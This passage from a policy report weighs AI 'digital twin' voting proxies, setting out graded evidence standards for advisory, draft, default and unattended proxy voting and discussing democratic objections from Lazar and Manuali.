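If elected politicians would otherwise decide, the proxy should be tested against Marta's representative on the same bills. The proxy might well be more faithful, as Lazar and Manuali accept, but voters can question a representative in public and remove her from office, and she can negotiate changes to a bill.

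Abstaining is the easiest alternative for a proxy to beat. On a yes-or-no measure, a proxy with accuracy a adds an average of 2a − 1 votes to its owner's side, so one that is right 60 per cent of the time adds a fifth of a vote, while abstaining adds none. Beating abstention is too low a standard for the city as a whole, because errors that many proxies share can change the result for everyone.

*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) reports that about one in ten Dutch voters uses a proxy, another person who casts their ballot, in national elections. This shows some willingness to let others vote on one's behalf, but it isn't evidence that people want someone else to predict their choice, because a voter can tell the proxy which box to mark.

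Before the trial starts, developers should state whether they are comparing the digital twin with voting in person or with not voting. Otherwise they could advertise its convenience to people who would have voted anyway, then defend its errors on the grounds that other users would not have voted at all. Researchers could ask participants beforehand whether they intend to vote, and report results separately for those who do and those who don't.

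### More power requires more evidence

No accepted standard specifies what evidence a proxy needs for a given level of power. The four grades in the table below are this report's own synthesis. Each grade also requires the evidence listed for the grades above it.

| Power | If the owner does nothing | Additional evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | No vote | Higher accuracy than the simple rules, and resistance to changed cues and manipulative text |
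| Draft vote that needs approval | No vote | Locked predictions on real ballots, and a measured rate at which owners catch errors |
| Default vote with a veto | The proxy's vote counts | Similar accuracy across groups, good calibration, proof that owners see notices in time, and limits on shared errors |
| Unattended voting | The proxy's vote counts, perhaps without the owner's knowledge | Success over several years and model updates, evidence about each person's proxy, and independent audits |

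An owner's approval of draft votes can't replace measured accuracy. People often accept answers they never gave, and they can also be wrong about which agent serves them better. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, 82 per cent of participants chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the alternative, but their expectations were often inaccurate. Researchers could measure how well owners supervise a proxy by reversing a few drafts on a mock ballot and counting how many reversals the owners catch. Participants would agree in advance to receive some false drafts without knowing which ones.

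The twin's power increases most when it votes by default, because its vote then counts even if the owner never reads the notice. Suppose 20 of 100 default votes are wrong, owners open half of the notices, and they catch 48 per cent of the errors they see, the best rate in the choice blindness experiments. About 15 wrong votes would still count.

Unattended delegation already exists in online discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of their views, and then writes opinions and ranks statements on their behalf. Users don't need to be present for most of the discussions or even know about them. If a user directs the agent to a particular discussion, it first interviews them in depth about the topic. The platform could be a good place to measure how far agents' unsupervised answers differ from those their users would give,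 although its rankings are not public votes.

Medical researchers have suggested something close to a draft vote. Earp and colleagues describe a proposal to have the predictor fill in an advance directive, a document that records a patient's wishes, while the person can still correct it. This saves the person some work and leaves the final decision to them.

At every grade, the evidence must cover consent, revocation, privacy and audit as well as accuracy. For consent, researchers can check whether owners understand what the proxy may do and how often it is wrong. The name "digital twin" may make this harder to understand, since Annoni and colleagues warn that it encourages misplaced trust. For revocation, a test should show that a cancelled proxy stops voting at once and that deleting a record also deletes the notes made from it. Fell let participants edit or delete their agent's description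 at any time, which is a sensible minimum.

Protecting privacy can affect accuracy. Earp and colleagues point out that an open model can run on a local computer, so that personal data never leave it. A developer who offers this option must test the local model, because results from a larger commercial model may not apply to it. An audit log that proves how Marta's proxy voted could also let an employer or a vote buyer check her vote. An auditor needs to verify the system without being able to show anyone else how Marta's proxy voted.

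### Objections that perfect accuracy would not answer

Lazar and Manuali set aside accuracy and ask what would be wrong with proxies that worked well. They list six things democracy provides: equal standing, control over those in power, participation, peaceful settlement of conflicts, the chance to change one's mind, and better decisions. Correctly predicting each person's vote does not secure all six.

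Proxies built from an initial survey treat preferences as fixed. Lazar and Manuali accept that repeated questioning could solve this, but their more fundamental objection is that a proxy can't replace the conversations through which people form their views. Talking to a neighbour whose child has asthma might change Marta's mind about the road charge, but the conversation would have value even if she voted the same way afterwards.

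This objection also makes proxies harder to test, because researchers can check a proxy only against votes that people still cast or views they still form. If Marta stops following local politics because her proxy votes for her, she may have no view on next year's measure to compare with the proxy's vote. Researchers could test part of this worry in a year-long trial by giving proxies to a random half of the participants, then comparing how much the two groups know about politics and discuss it.

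Lazar and Manuali also doubt that the losing side would accept the result, because nobody can fully inspect how a language model reached its answer, whereas anyone can understand a majority vote. This objection is stronger against a model that writes a compromise for everyone than against proxies, whose votes officials can count in the usual way. But after a 52 to 48 result, the losers could still reasonably ask whether voters or a software update had decided it. Audits and published tests would help, though probably only for people who already trust the auditors.

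Responsibility is harder to settle with evidence. A citizen who votes to cut a service can be asked to defend her choice, and knowing this may make her think about the people who use the service. If her proxy votes the same way, she can say she never considered the matter. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes research in which delegation led people to behave more selfishly or even cheat. If that happens in politics, a proxy could follow a citizen's instructions exactly and still cast votes she would be ashamed to cast herself.

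The best reply is that some people don't have time to vote well. A nurse with two jobs and 40 measures on her ballot may not deliberate about most of them anyway. Without a proxy, she might leave them blank or follow her party. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* notes that prominent models of participation link abstention to the effort of deciding, and that abstention isn't random. Telling her to take part more fully does little to help if she can't. A proxy that handled 35 minor measures could even give her time to think about the other five.

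This is a good reason to run trials, but it assumes that busy people would use proxies and spend the saved time in this way. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* treats the benefit of offering delegation as a premise because no study has established it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* also describes an experiment with AI delegates in a game about shared risk, after which most participants said they would prefer to play themselves. The unequal payoffs may partly explain this preference, so the experiment doesn't show that voters would share it.

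A simpler tool than a proxy may also be enough for busy people. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to help citizens find and understand information. A trial could offer some infrequent voters a proxy and others a short, neutral guide that answers their questions about each measure. If the guide got most of its users to vote, the city would have little reason to let software choose their votes.
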